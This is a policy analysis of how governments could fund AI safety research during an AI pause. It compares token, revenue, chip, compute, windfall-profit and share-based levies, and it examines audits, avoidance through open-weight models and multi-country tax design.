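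Senator Sanders's bill, which would take half the stock of large AI companies in a one-time tax, deals with the problem by reorganizing the companies. Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) reports that they would have to separate their AI and non-AI businesses, and the government would take shares only in the AI part. The search business would then at least have to buy its model at a stated price, though the two businesses could still agree on a low price if they had the same owners. Separating the businesses also seems far too disruptive for a levy of less than 1 percent.

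The Sanders bill defines AI businesses broadly enough to include AI data centers and computing infrastructure, according to Thomson Reuters' *Sanders calls for tax on systemically important AI activity payable in equity*, and the tax would apply above $200 million in gross receipts. A revenue levy that borrowed this definition would tax the rent a developer pays to a data-center owner, then tax the developer's sales of the tokens produced there.

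A good rule for bundled products would be to count the separate price of the AI features where a company actually sells the product both with and without them, and the market value of the tokens everywhere else. This rule would be harder for companies to manipulate than a judgment about how much of a product is AI. Chemical importers had a lot of trouble with that kind of judgment under Superfund.

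### Should businesses pay?

A revenue tax accumulates when one company's AI product goes into another's. For example, a developer sells $100 of tokens to a software firm. The firm builds them into a $300 customer-service program for a call center, which sells a $500 automated service to a shop. A 3 percent tax on each sale takes $3, $9 and $15, for a total of $27, or 5.4 percent of the final price. A single company that did everything itself would owe only $15, so the tax would encourage firms to merge.

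The business exemption that Korinek and Lockwood recommend would avoid this. In an example quoted by TaxProf Blog, someone who uses ChatGPT to write a love letter would pay the tax, but someone who uses it to build an advertising campaign would not. *Position*, by Lucas Irwin, Tung-Yu Wu and Fazl Barez, includes the same exemption.

Exempting business purchases would remove the waste but also most of the revenue. Assuming businesses buy four fifths of AI services, the base would fall from $200 billion to $40 billion. Raising $1 billion before a pause would then require a rate of 2.8 to 3.6 percent, five times the rate without the exemption. In the worst case for a broad pause, the rate would be 6 percent. The higher target would require 28 to 36 percent before a pause and 60 percent in the worst case, which no consumer tax could sustain. Freelancers who use one account for both work and personal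 tasks would also have a reason to call it a business account.

In his op-ed, Casar argues for taxing AI used by big corporations at a higher rate than AI used by individuals. He calls slower corporate adoption "a feature as much as a bug" because it would delay layoffs. There is no reason for a levy that funds safety research to change how firms use existing models, so it should treat businesses and individuals the same.

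A credit for resellers would solve most of the problem without the loss of revenue. The software firm in the example would owe $9 on its sale but subtract the $3 the developer had already paid. The call center would owe $15 and subtract $9. The total would be $15, the same as for the single company. A business that uses AI for its own work without reselling it would get no credit, so the levy would keep most of its base. This still taxes a good that firms use in production, which goes against Diamond and Mirrlees's theorem, but at 1 percent or less the waste is too small to justify giving up most of the base.

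A levy of this size probably wouldn't discourage much experimentation either. The AI Daily Brief warns that a token tax would make companies even less willing to try uncertain uses of AI, and that large firms could negotiate discounts that small ones couldn't. At 0.7 percent, a small firm that spent $50,000 a year on experiments would pay at most $350.

### Miscounted tokens

A developer knows how many tokens its model produced, but customers and tax officials see only the answer, so the developer could cheat on a token levy in several ways. Text can be split into tokens in more than one valid way, and the developer could report the split with the fewest. It could leave out the hidden tokens that a model produces while reasoning. It could also report that a cheaper model had done the work.

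*Position* proposes a three-stage audit, run mainly by the cloud company whose machines the developer rents. In the first stage, the cloud company checks the reported token count against its own records without looking inside the model. Cloud companies already record how much computing a customer uses and for what kind of work, but they would have to start recording tokens too, while protecting users' privacy.

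If that check fails, officials use a norm, an approach borrowed from Norway's oil tax. They work out how many tokens a model of that type uses per answer on average and charge the developer as if it had used that many. Suppose a developer reports a billion answers and a trillion tokens from a model that normally uses 3,000 tokens per answer. The norm would be three trillion tokens, so at $10 per million and a 5 percent rate, the tax would rise from $500,000 to $1.5 million.

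In the last stage, outside auditors get access to the model and can check the count directly. Developers would resist this because it could expose trade secrets, so the paper treats it as a last resort. But by the paper's own account, the first two stages are unsolved research problems, so a government starting today would need outside audits every time.

The norm is also flawed because a company whose model really does give short answers would pay for tokens it never produced, unless it agreed to a full audit. Under the paper's proposal, the same duties would apply to a company such as Google that owns both the model and the data center, so it would be checking its own figures.

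Customer invoices may be a better check on token counts than any of this. A developer that charges by the token has an incentive to bill for many tokens and report few for tax. To cheat, it would have to keep two sets of figures, and any large customer's records would reveal the difference. Free chatbots and subscriptions have no such invoices, but a levy on subscription revenue doesn't need a token count. Audits would matter mostly for free use and for sales between affiliates.

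The three researchers argue that running the scheme would cost very little compared with the labor taxes that governments could lose to automation. That argument doesn't apply to a research levy. If the auditors and the norm-setting commission cost $100 million a year, they would use up a tenth of the lower target.

### Open-weight models

The simplest way for a company to avoid a levy on AI sales is to download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its parameters, and run it on its own or rented chips. No developer sells the company any tokens, so there is no AI revenue to tax.

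Under H.R. 10044, the company running an open-weight model would pay if it used the model to reduce workforce costs, according to the Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026). This test would be hard to apply. A hospital might run a model that summarizes patients' notes and then leave two clerical jobs unfilled. Whether it owed the tax would depend on why it hadn't hired for those jobs. The test also has nothing to do with safety research, so a safety levy should drop it.

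Cuban would exempt open-source models and AI that runs on personal devices, to avoid holding back innovation. Exempting personal devices is sensible, since nobody could inspect every laptop. Exempting open-source models would lose a lot of revenue in a long pause, as free models caught up with paid ones.

A higher levy would lead more companies to switch to running their own models. A company that spends $1 million a year on AI would save $7,000 by avoiding a 0.7 percent levy, too little to pay for running its own model. At 12 percent it would save $120,000, enough to hire an engineer. At low rates, the main risk is that companies switch for other reasons, which would still shrink the tax base. If a quarter of AI spending moved to self-run models, the rate on the rest would have to rise by a third to raise the same amount.

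*Position* suggests research into an international register of advanced chips to show officials who could be running models privately. It would also welcome a combination of token taxes and taxes on computing. A government could fairly simply charge companies that run open-weight models in large data centers 1 to 2 cents per chip-hour, about 0.7 percent of the rental price, and charge companies that sell AI 0.7 percent of their revenue. Neither group would gain much by switching, although companies below the size threshold would pay nothing.

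The U.S. Senate's proposed *National Workforce Transition Fund Act* (2026) avoids these problems by funding its programs through a charge on AI infrastructure "rather than taxing artificial intelligence usage or innovation directly." Such a charge covers self-run models, but it does not draw on invoices, the clearest records in the industry.

### Who would want AI sales to grow?

Customers can keep buying existing models during a pause, so a levy on AI sales would give the government less reason to end the pause early than a levy on chips would. But a sales levy would also give the government a reason to want those models to sell.

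Casar wants a tax that raises more money for jobs as AI use grows, because he expects the need for jobs to grow with it. For safety research, tying funding to AI use could be harmful. Suppose an institute funded by the levy found a serious flaw in a model that earned $20 billion a year and recommended taking it off the market. With a levy of 1 percent, the recommendation would cost the institute up to $200 million, a fifth of a $1 billion budget. Its researchers might make the recommendation anyway, but critics could reasonably wonder whether they had left other flaws unreported.

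A treasury that kept any surplus would have the same problem on a larger scale. A 3 percent levy would raise at least $4.2 billion a year, and only $1 billion would go to research under the lower target. Ministers would soon find uses for the remaining $3.2 billion or more. They would then have a reason to oppose limits on how people use existing models, and to want better models as soon as sales slowed.

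Fixing the total would remove most of these incentives. Congress sets the amount that tobacco companies pay the Food and Drug Administration each year, and the agency divides it among them by market share. An AI levy could raise a fixed $1 billion the same way. Anthropic, with $68 billion of roughly $200 billion in sales, would owe about $340 million. If every company's sales fell by 40 percent, it would still owe the same amount, and its effective rate would rise from 0.5 to 0.8 percent. The institute could then recommend withdrawing a model without cutting its own budget, because the other sellers would make up the difference.

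The companies would have a stronger reason to report rivals' hidden sales, since every dollar a rival hid would raise their own bills. They would also pay more whenever customers moved to open-weight models, so this design works best with the matching charge on chip-hours. The levy would not raise more money when AI sales grew, although the treasury would still collect income tax on the industry's profits and its employees' pay.

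## Could the levy take only exceptional profits?

A levy on exceptional profits would in theory discourage very little, but officials would have to work out how much of a company's profit was exceptional. Companies also have many legal ways to report less profit than they made.

### Rent, or the winnings from a gamble?

The normal return on an investment includes a premium for risk, so economic rent is hardest to distinguish from that return after a risky investment has paid off.

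Suppose ten developers each raise $1 billion. Investors expect one to succeed and nine to lose everything, and they could have earned 8 percent elsewhere. To match that return across all ten, the successful developer has to be worth $10.8 billion. Afterwards, that looks like an enormous windfall. But if the government took half of the winner's return above 8 percent, its investors would keep $5.94 billion. The ten investments together would have lost about 40 percent, so nobody who expected the tax would have made them.

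Korinek and Lockwood call profits that repay earlier investment quasi-rents, and warn against confusing them with true rents. Frontier AI profits probably include a lot of quasi-rents, since developers lost money for years to build the models they now sell. A surprise levy would still raise money from them, because the developers have already made the investment. But it would also make investors warier of future risky projects, whether in AI or in medicine.

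Some of the profit during a pause would be economic rent. A developer would earn more without investing anything, because it would no longer have to pay for frontier experiments, and hardly anyone bought its shares in the hope of a pause.

### Two formulas and one developer

One way to calculate excess profit is to subtract an allowed return on the money invested:

excess profit = profit − (allowed rate × capital)

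The other is to compare profit with an earlier period. The European Union did this in 2022 for oil, gas, coal and refining companies:

excess profit = profit − (1.2 × average profit in four earlier years)

Suppose a developer lost $2 billion, $4 billion, $6 billion and $8 billion in the four years before a pause. It owns $40 billion of computers and buildings, and during the pause it earns $10 billion a year.

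| Formula | Profit treated as normal | Excess profit | Rate that raises $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent return on equipment | $4 billion | $6 billion | 17% |
| 10 percent return on equipment and past losses | $6 billion | $4 billion | 25% |
| Earlier average, with a negative average counted as zero | $0 | $10 billion | 10% |
| Earlier average, with the losses left in | −$6 billion | $16 billion | 6% |

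The answers differ by a factor of four. The last one is absurd because the excess is larger than the whole profit. The EU's rules avoided this by counting a negative average as zero. Under that rule, the developer would still owe tax on its whole profit, although it would need two years of such profits to recover its losses.

An allowed return seems fairer, but it depends on the return investors require, which nobody can observe. Investors in risky startups might well demand 25 percent. At that rate, the normal profit on equipment and past losses would be $15 billion, and the developer would owe nothing. Capital is also hard to measure, because accounting rules mostly treat research as a cost in the year it happens. A developer's models, its most valuable asset, therefore barely appear in its accounts. Adding past losses to the equipment is a rough way to count some of that spending as capital.

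An earlier average would cause the opposite problem for Nvidia. Its operating income averaged something like $60 billion over its last four full financial years, so the EU formula would treat about $72 billion as normal, and most of its current $310 billion a year in operating income would count as excess. But if a broad pause cut data-center sales by 80 percent, operating income would fall to around $52 billion a year. Nvidia would then owe nothing, while the developer that had only just stopped losing money would still owe the levy.

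Korinek and Lockwood describe a tax that does not require choosing an allowed return. It falls on cash flow, with an immediate deduction for investment and none for interest. For this to work, the government has to treat gains and losses alike, so it refunds its share of a company's losses. At a 20 percent rate, the government would have paid the invented developer $4 billion before the pause and collected $2 billion in the pause's first year, which makes the tax a poor way to start a research fund.

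The government could instead let the developer carry its losses forward with interest. At 8 percent, the developer wouldn't owe anything until the third year of the pause.

### Why taxable profit can stay near zero

Companies calculate profit once for investors and again for the tax authorities, and the two results can be very different. A levy that used the income tax's definition of profit would also allow all of its deductions.

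Past losses are the biggest problem for a levy on developers. US law lets a company carry them forward indefinitely and use them to offset up to 80 percent of its taxable income in a later year. The invented developer has $20 billion of losses, so it would report taxable profit of $2 billion in each of the first two years of the pause and $6 billion in the third. A 10 percent levy would raise $200 million, $200 million and $600 million, compared with $1 billion a year if it applied to accounting profit. The earlier estimates assumed that companies would avoid at most half of a profits levy, but this ordinary rule would remove 80 percent of it for two years.

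Companies can also deduct the full cost of new equipment in the year they start using it. A data-center owner that earns $10 billion before equipment costs and buys $10 billion of servers has no taxable profit. U.S. Senator Mark Warner's S. 5054, the *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026*, would end this for AI data centers. Under the usual schedule for computers, the owner would deduct $2 billion in the first year, leaving $8 billion of taxable profit, and $3.2 billion in the second.

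The owner would still deduct $10 billion eventually, so S. 5054 would mostly change the timing. That could reduce what a levy raises during a pause. If the pause began a year after the purchase, an owner that had already deducted the full cost would have no deductions left, while one covered by the bill would still have $3.2 billion to subtract. The bill would therefore raise taxable profit while the industry was buying equipment and lower it once buying stopped.

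It also exempts buildings with a LEED Gold or Platinum environmental rating. Earning the rating probably costs little compared with the chips inside, so many owners would presumably do it to keep the deduction.

Stock pay can make a developer's taxable profit much smaller than the profit in its accounts. When employees use options to buy shares, the company can usually deduct their gain. If a developer granted 50 million options at $20 a share and employees used them when the price was $100, it could deduct $4 billion. Its accounts might show a cost of only $250 million, based on the options' value when it granted them. A pause that lowered the share price would reduce the deduction for options not yet used, but the developer would still have losses to carry forward from those already used.

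Developers can also book profits in low-tax countries. A developer might license its models to an Irish subsidiary for $1 billion a year. If the subsidiary sold $10 billion of AI services and had $4 billion in other costs, $5 billion of profit would stay in Ireland. A global minimum tax reduces the benefit of shifting profits this way, but a US levy on domestic profit would still miss the $5 billion. The government could instead tax a share of worldwide profit equal to the American share of sales, since customers are harder to move than licenses.

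Losses abroad can also reduce taxable profits at home. In 2026 UK chancellor Rachel Reeves complained that some oil and gas groups used foreign branches to pay little or no corporation tax on their UK energy trading, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The government expected its rule changes to raise hundreds of millions of pounds a year.

A levy would do better to start from the profit that companies report to investors, because managers usually want that figure to be high. Since 2023 Congress has required very large corporations to pay at least 15 percent of a version of their accounting profit, although it still allows them faster deductions for equipment. A safety levy could disallow those deductions and ignore losses from before it began. The hypothetical developer would then owe tax on the full $10 billion, though its investors could fairly object that they hadn't yet got their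 money back.

### What windfall taxes have raised

Governments have taxed windfalls in the oil and gas industry several times, and their revenue forecasts have ranged from very good to hopeless.

| Levy | Forecast | Raised | Share of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| US crude oil windfall profit tax, fiscal years 1980–1990 | $393 billion | $80 billion | 20% |
| EU solidarity contribution, 2022 and 2023 | €25 billion | €26.2 billion by June 2024 | 105% |
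| UK Energy Profits Levy, 2022–23 to 2024–25 | £26.0 billion | £10.0 billion | 38% |

The US tax was really an excise tax rather than a tax on profit. The Congressional Research Service's *The Crude Oil Windfall Profit Tax of the 1980s* describes it as a tax on the gap between the market price of a barrel and a base price that rose with inflation. In 1980 oil averaged $32.37 a barrel, and the base price for most older wells was $12.81. A major oil company paid 70 percent of the difference, or about $13.70 a barrel. By 1988 the average price had fallen to $13.25 and the base price had risen to $19.54, so there was no gap to tax.

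Forecasters in 1980 expected oil prices to keep rising, and some thought they would reach $50 or $60 a barrel by 1985. Receipts peaked at $22 billion in 1982 and fell to $15 million in 1987. Congress repealed the tax the next year, partly because it raised almost nothing but still required a lot of paperwork from the industry and the IRS. The Congressional Research Service estimates that the tax also reduced domestic oil production by 1.2 to 8 percent.

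The government gained only about $38 billion of the $80 billion, because companies could deduct the tax from their taxable income and so paid less income tax. A deductible AI levy would have the same effect. At today's 21 percent corporate rate, raising $1 billion for research could cost the Treasury about $210 million in other revenue.

The EU's contribution is the successful example. Member states charged at least 33 percent of excess profits, or used a similar national tax, and the European Commission's *Report on Chapter III of Council Regulation (EU) No 2022/1854* (2025) forecasts a total of €28.7 billion. Governments adopted the contribution in October 2022, when companies had already earned much of that year's profit and couldn't easily avoid the charge. It also covered only two years, so any forecast had to stay accurate for only a short time.

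But the money was slow to arrive. When the Commission first reported, in November 2023, governments had collected €6.9 billion of the €17.6 billion they expected for 2022. Receipts were also uneven. Poland, Italy and the Netherlands collected 72 percent of the total, and several countries collected nothing. A research institute that depended on one country's receipts could have waited years for very little.

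The UK's levy is closer to what a long pause would need, because the government has kept extending it. It began in May 2022 as a 25 percent surcharge on oil and gas profits, due to end in 2025. The rate is now 38 percent and the end date is March 2030, according to the Office for Budget Responsibility's *Oil and gas revenues*. Companies facing a "temporary" AI levy would probably expect it to be raised and extended too.

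Forecasts for the UK levy have been unreliable. The official forecast for the same three years fell from £26 billion in November 2022 to £15.6 billion four months later, according to figures published by the Scottish Government (2026). The first forecast was based on very high gas prices, which then fell. The rules also let companies deduct more than they spent on new investment, at one stage £129 for every £100. *The windfall tax was supposed to rein in fossil fuel profits* (2023), from the New Economics Foundation, a campaigning think tank, estimated that a loophole in the levy was worth up to £18 billion over three years, which is more than the levy has raised in total. Tomlinson (2025), answering for the Treasury in *Offshore Industry*, gave receipts of just over £11 billion since 2022 and a forecast of £8.5 billion for the six years to 2031.

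North Sea companies have also found a way to use old losses, by merging with profitable companies and setting the losses against their partners' taxable income. Ithaca, which had $4.5 billion of tax losses, combined its assets with those of the Italian company Eni, and Equinor, with about $7.6 billion, agreed to merge its North Sea business with Shell's, according to IENE's *North Sea Oil Deals Allow Companies to Offset Billions in Tax Liabilities* (2025). The trade publication OGV Energy reports that official forecasters partly blamed mergers for a £2.5 billion cut to expected North Sea revenue in 2025–26. The mergers mainly reduced revenue from the UK's ordinary taxes on oil companies, because companies can't use losses from before the windfall levy began to reduce what they owe under it.

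During a pause, a profitable cloud company could be tempted to buy an AI developer with tens of billions of dollars of losses to subtract from its own profits. US law already limits how quickly a buyer can use such losses, but a levy that ignored past losses would remove the temptation. The UK's ring fence stops oil companies from subtracting losses in other businesses from their North Sea profits. An AI levy would need a similar rule for companies such as Google, though deciding which costs belong to AI would be much harder than deciding which belong to an oil field.

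The British government plans a permanent windfall tax, and *Oil and Gas Price Mechanism Summary of Responses* explains its decision to tax revenue when prices are unusually high. That is much closer to the American approach of 1980 than to a tax on profit. The AI equivalent would be a tax on high chip rents during a chip halt. If rents rose from $2 to $3 an hour and owners sold all 140 billion chip-hours, a 1 percent levy on the increase would raise $1.4 billion a year. The levy would raise nothing if rents fell, so it could supplement a research budget but not reliably fund one.

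### The Windfall Clause

Companies could also promise in advance to give away part of any extraordinary profit. In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at the University of Oxford proposed such a promise, called the Windfall Clause. A developer would sign the clause while huge profits were still unlikely, when signing would cost almost nothing, and a court could enforce it later.

The proposal applied to profits that only a transformative breakthrough could produce, on the scale of 1 percent of the world's yearly output, which is now about $1.2 trillion. That is nearly four times Nvidia's current operating income. A developer that earned $20 billion or $30 billion a year because a pause had cut its research costs would owe nothing.

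No large developer seems to have signed a windfall clause. OpenAI had already made a similar commitment in 2019, when it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and promised the rest to its nonprofit parent. It dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025, and the nonprofit instead received an ordinary stake of about a quarter of the company. Discussion has since moved toward public ownership of shares. OpenAI has proposed a public wealth fund, and Anthropic has called for national funds.

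### Paying the tax in shares

Senator Sanders's S. 4825, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), would create such a fund without waiting for profits. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million and give them to the Treasury. The company would pay no cash, but its existing owners' stake would fall by half. Each time it issued more shares, including to employees, the Treasury would receive the same number.

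A levy paid in shares avoids most of the problems with taxable profit. Old losses and fast write-offs don't reduce the number of shares a company has, and moving profits to Ireland doesn't help the company because the fund would own half of the parent.

Shares are a much worse way to pay salaries every year, because the bill doesn't allow any payment to require their sale. Unless the fund's managers chose to sell, the cash would have to come from dividends, which companies that are losing money or growing fast rarely pay. The fund would look more than large enough, since Congress could spend up to 5 percent of its average value each year, less running costs. At that rate, $1 billion a year would take $20 billion of shares, and $10 billion would take $200 billion.

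A pause would also reduce the shares' value. Suppose the fund held $200 billion of shares in developers and chip companies, and their prices fell by 60 percent halfway through the year. The fund's average value that year would be $140 billion, which would allow payments of $7 billion, and the next year's limit would be $4 billion. Shares in companies that owned data centers might lose less value in a chip halt.

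Korinek and Lockwood like shares because the public's stake grows if AI transforms the economy, just as taxes on wages shrink. If AI stalls, the returns stay modest, but that is when a research budget for a pause needs money. The fund could solve this by selling a few shares early. About 2 percent of a $200 billion holding would cover the $4.5 billion reserve, which could sit in government bonds until a pause began.

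The shares would also come with votes, which a seven-member commission would use to promote public safety, among other goals. Its representatives on company boards could put those goals ahead of profit. With half the votes, the commission might be able to make a developer do more safety research itself, though that wouldn't fund outside laboratories.

Ownership would give the government a large financial incentive to end the pause. If it held $500 billion of AI shares and expected lifting the pause to raise their price by 30 percent, it would expect to gain $150 billion, which is 150 times a $1 billion research budget. Thomson Reuters reports a broader objection from Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, who thinks the government can't be neutral if it owns part of the AI companies it buys from, regulates and can prosecute.

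### Padded costs

A tax on excess profit makes spending cheaper for the companies that owe it. At a rate of 50 percent, a company that spends another $100 million on offices, bonuses or consultants reduces its levy by $50 million, so the government in effect pays half. During World War II the top US rate on excess profits reached 95 percent, so companies paid as little as 5 cents of each extra dollar they spent.

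A formula with an allowed return also rewards companies for claiming more capital. With a 10 percent allowed return and a 50 percent levy, a developer that overstated the value of its data centers by $1 billion would save $50 million a year.

Under a levy on profits, developers could deduct the cost of the smaller frontier experiments that a narrow pause would still allow. A 50 percent levy would in effect cover half the cost of work that a stricter pause would stop, while a 5 percent levy would cover only 5 percent. This is a good argument for a low rate on a broad definition of profit, even though the economics of rent would allow a high rate on a narrow one.

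### Credits for a company's own safety research

The government could let developers subtract their own safety spending from the levy. Two law professors, Mirit Eyal and Yonathan Arbel, propose a broader version in an article abstracted on TaxProf Blog (*Eyal & Arbel*). They would redirect existing research tax credits toward AI safety, give customers credits for buying safe AI, and fund public safety research with rising tax penalties on companies that don't comply.

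A credit could easily use up the whole levy. On the earlier estimate, Anthropic's safety work already uses $1.2 billion to $1.8 billion of computing a year. If companies split a $1 billion levy by sales, Anthropic would owe about $340 million. A 20 percent credit would be worth $240 million to $360 million, so it might cancel Anthropic's bill without producing any new research.

Congress could limit the credit to spending above an earlier level, as it does with the general research credit. That would avoid paying for work that companies already do, but it would give them a stronger reason to relabel other work. Training a model to follow instructions, for example, makes it both safer and easier to sell. If a developer moved $500 million of such work into its safety budget, it would save $100 million in tax, and an auditor would have trouble proving that the new label was wrong. Eyal and Arbel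 are surely aware of this risk, since they complain of "safety-washing."

A credit for money or computing a developer gives to independent laboratories would be much easier to check, because the laboratories would have records of receiving it. The law would have to exclude laboratories the developer controls. It would also have to set a price for donated computing, or a developer could claim $3 an hour for idle chips that nobody wanted to rent at $1.

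Penalties would be a poor source of money for a research institute. They raise very little if they work, so the institute would depend on developers continuing to break the rules.

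## Could one country levy it alone?

The United States could probably raise $1 billion a year on its own, since most of the companies that sell advanced chips and AI services are American. Any other country could tax only part of the industry, mainly through its own customers and data centers. To raise $10 billion a year, even the United States would want other countries to join, because the higher rates might push some business abroad.

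### Which government can reach each base

A country could charge a chip levy to the designer, the manufacturer or the importer. Four of the five big chip sellers that Epoch AI tracks are American, and the United States could tax their sales worldwide. Taiwan could tax production instead, because TSMC makes most of their chips. In the earlier example, TSMC charged $6,000 for a chip that Nvidia sold for $30,000, so raising $300 on each chip would take 5 percent of TSMC's price but 1 percent of Nvidia's. Taiwan also depends on the United States for its defense and is unlikely to impose such a tax if the United States objected.

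Neither government could tax chips that Chinese companies design and make at home; only China could. The food-delivery company Meituan says it trained a model with 1.6 trillion parameters entirely on Chinese-made processors (Fortune, 2026).

In the case of a tax on computing, only the country where a data center stands can read its meters and count its machines. In 2024, according to the International Energy Agency, the United States used about 45 percent of the world's data-center electricity, China 25 percent and Europe 15 percent. AI computing seems to be more concentrated. Epoch AI's 2025 count of large AI clusters found about three quarters of their capacity in the United States and 15 percent in China, though it covered only a fraction of the world's chips. Together the two countries have about 70 percent of the tax base by the first measure and 90 percent by the second.

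Either the seller's country or the customer's can tax AI revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic earn more than half of the roughly $200 billion a year that customers spend on generative AI. They take 89 percent of the revenue of 34 leading AI startups, according to an analysis that The Decoder summarizes. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that China's six leading firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as those two companies combined. That is about $10 billion a year, or 5 percent of total spending.

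China's share would be far larger under a fixed charge per token than under a levy on revenue. A Chinese official said that Chinese models processed about 140 trillion tokens a day in March, according to BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies. That is about 51 quadrillion tokens a year. At Mark Cuban's maximum of 50 cents per million tokens, the annual charge would be about $26 billion, more than twice the six firms' revenue, so China would have an obvious reason to refuse. A levy of 0.7 percent of revenue would cost the six firms only about $70 million.

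Any country can tax sales to its own customers, wherever the seller's servers are. *Position* presents this as an advantage for countries that have no AI companies or data centers. Most governments could do this through their existing value-added tax (VAT), which businesses collect at each stage of production and customers end up paying. About 170 countries have one, according to Bloomberg Government.

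Nvidia earns most of the exceptional profits and pays most of its tax in the United States. Some of the profit may be going to its suppliers, though. High-bandwidth memory now makes up 63 percent of the component cost of AI chips, according to Epoch AI, and two of the three big makers, SK Hynix and Samsung, are South Korean.

| Levy base | Who can reach it | Countries that would cover most of it |
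|---|---|---|
| Chip sales | The designer's, manufacturer's or importer's country | The United States, with China for its own chips |
| Data-center computing | The country where the data center stands | The United States and China, then Europe |
| AI revenue | The seller's or the customer's country | The United States as seller; a much longer list as customers |
| Exceptional profits | The country that taxes the company | The United States, then Taiwan and South Korea |

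### What would move abroad

Chip designers would find it hard to leave the US. If a company moves its legal home abroad but the same shareholders keep at least 80 percent of it, US law still treats it as American. A bigger risk is that buyers switch to designers the levy doesn't reach. Hardly any would switch to avoid a 1 percent levy, and export controls already push Chinese firms toward domestic chips much harder than a small levy would. At 17 percent, the worst case for the higher target, some buyers outside China might switch too.

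A company can't move an existing data center, but it can choose where to build the next one. A levy of 0.5 percent on the deemed receipts of the one-gigawatt site described earlier would cost about $41 million a year, about the same as an extra half cent per kilowatt-hour of electricity. Power prices already differ by more than that from place to place. At 4.8 percent, the top rate for the higher target, the levy would be about $400 million a year, or more than 5 percent of the site's annual cost, and a company choosing between Texas and Alberta would take it into account.

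There seems to be little direct evidence on how data centers respond to national taxes. *Position* cites research showing that innovative people and firms tend to settle where taxes are lower, but the main study it relies on is about inventors, who can move much more easily than data centers.

Companies can also send work to data centers they already have abroad. In a broad pause, developers would have spare chips in many countries and could serve customers from wherever the tax was lowest. A chip halt would prevent companies from building new data centers in untaxed countries, but not from shifting work to existing ones. A yearly charge on each installed chip would work better than a charge on use, because the owner would owe the same amount whether the chip was busy or idle.

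Revenue could move abroad on paper if, for example, a multinational had its Dublin office buy the tokens that its Chicago staff use. European VAT rules require sellers to collect two matching pieces of evidence of where a consumer lives, such as a billing address and the country of a bank card. Business purchases are harder to check, but at tax rates below 1 percent few companies would save enough to bother. Profits are the easiest base to move, since a company can shift them through a licensing contract with a foreign subsidiary.

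### Border adjustments and Wyden's gap

A border adjustment charges imports at the domestic rate and refunds the levy on exports, so a company that moved abroad to serve customers at home would not escape the levy. The adjustment is fairly simple for chips, which customs officers can find in imported servers. It is harder for computing, because a buyer in Ohio doesn't know how many chip-hours in Quebec went into an answer. The EU's carbon charge on imports has the same problem with emissions from making steel and cement, and uses default values when producers don't supply good figures.

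If a third of a developer's sales were abroad, refunding the levy on those sales would cut its payment by a third, and the government would have to raise the rate by half to make up the loss. At rates below 1 percent, skipping the refund is probably better, except on exported chips, where the Constitution may require a refund.

Senator Wyden's proposal has no adjustment for computing. The Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff describe a tax that covers only data centers in the United States. Their white paper leaves foreign sites that serve Americans for "further consideration," and suggests that non-tax barriers and America's lead in data centers may prevent some of the avoidance. Export controls are presumably one of those barriers, but Washington is already allowing large orders, as in its deal with Qatar.

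Oddly, the paper is much stricter about data centers in space. Under its proposal, American customers would have to withhold tax from payments to any operator that claimed its satellites were foreign. The same rule could apply to a data center in Canada. The United States already has a similar tax on insurance, which is 4 percent on casualty premiums paid to foreign insurers and 1 percent on reinsurance. At a rate of 0.5 percent, an American firm that paid a Canadian data center $100 million a year would send the IRS $500,000.

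Withholding works only when there is a payment to withhold from. It would miss an American developer's own data center in Canada, unless the law estimated an internal price, as the white paper does for domestic sites. It would also miss a foreign company that serves American users for free. Tax treaties might exempt some payments, as they already do for some insurers.

### Digital services taxes and American retaliation

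Digital services taxes are the nearest precedent for taxing AI revenue without waiting for other countries. They charge large technology companies a percentage of what they earn from a country's users, even if the company has no office there. EconoFact's *The US – EU Dispute Over Digital Services Taxes* lists rates of 3 percent in France and Italy, 5 percent in Austria and 7.5 percent in Hungary.

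The taxes have raised a fair amount of money. CCIA's *2026 Status of Key Digital Services Taxes* (2026), which calls them discriminatory, estimates that Austria, France, Italy, Spain and the UK collected about $3.6 billion in 2025 and $13.1 billion since 2020. In 2024, the UK raised £700 million and France €756 million, according to the Tax Foundation, a Washington think tank.

The United States objects because most of the companies that pay are American. Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 lets it impose tariffs on countries whose trade practices it judges unfair. In January 2021, the US trade representative's office published reports criticizing the taxes of six countries. A truce followed while governments negotiated a global tax deal. The United States ended its last cases, against India and Turkey, in December 2022, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

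That truce is over. In June 2025 Canada dropped its digital services tax the day before the first payments were due, after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. In April 2026 the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said that new section 301 actions were in draft (Hubacker 2026, *Digital services taxes target of draft Section 301 actions, USTR says*). On June 26 Trump threatened a 100 percent tariff on all goods from any country that imposed a digital services tax, regardless of any trade deal it had signed (Xinhua 2026, *Trump vows 100-pct tariff on countries imposing digital services tax*).

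The United States doesn't seem to have imposed the tariff. The section 301 cases that USTR (2026) decided against 14 economies in November concern excess manufacturing capacity. So far, American pressure seems to have been better at stopping new taxes than at removing old ones. The next test may be Belgium, which EconoFact expects to introduce a 3 percent tax in 2027.

A European levy on AI revenue would look like another digital services tax to Washington, since two American companies would pay most of it. VAT is less open to this objection because domestic and foreign sellers pay it alike. If consumers in countries with a VAT spent $20 billion a year on AI and the average rate were 20 percent, their governments would already be collecting $4 billion. They could give a quarter of it to safety research without a new tax, but finance ministers would resist because this would leave $1 billion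 less for everything else.

### The two global tax reforms

In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on two reforms of company taxation, known as Pillar One and Pillar Two. Pillar One would have let countries tax very large companies according to where their customers are. It would have covered groups with more than €20 billion of revenue and a profit margin above 10 percent, and let the customers' countries tax a quarter of the profit above that margin.

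At its third-quarter pace, Nvidia earns about $310 billion a year on revenue of about $463 billion. Its profit above a 10 percent margin is about $264 billion, and under the treaty the United States would have had to share the right to tax a quarter of that, or $66 billion. Much of that right would have been allocated back to the United States, because many of Nvidia's customers are American, but Washington was understandably reluctant. The treaty could not in practice take effect without the United States, and governments never opened it for signature.

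Pillar Two, a 15 percent minimum tax on large multinationals, took effect in dozens of countries. If a subsidiary pays only 9 percent in one country, the parent company's government can collect the other 6 percent. If that government doesn't, other countries where the group operates can. A country therefore gains little by undercutting the minimum.

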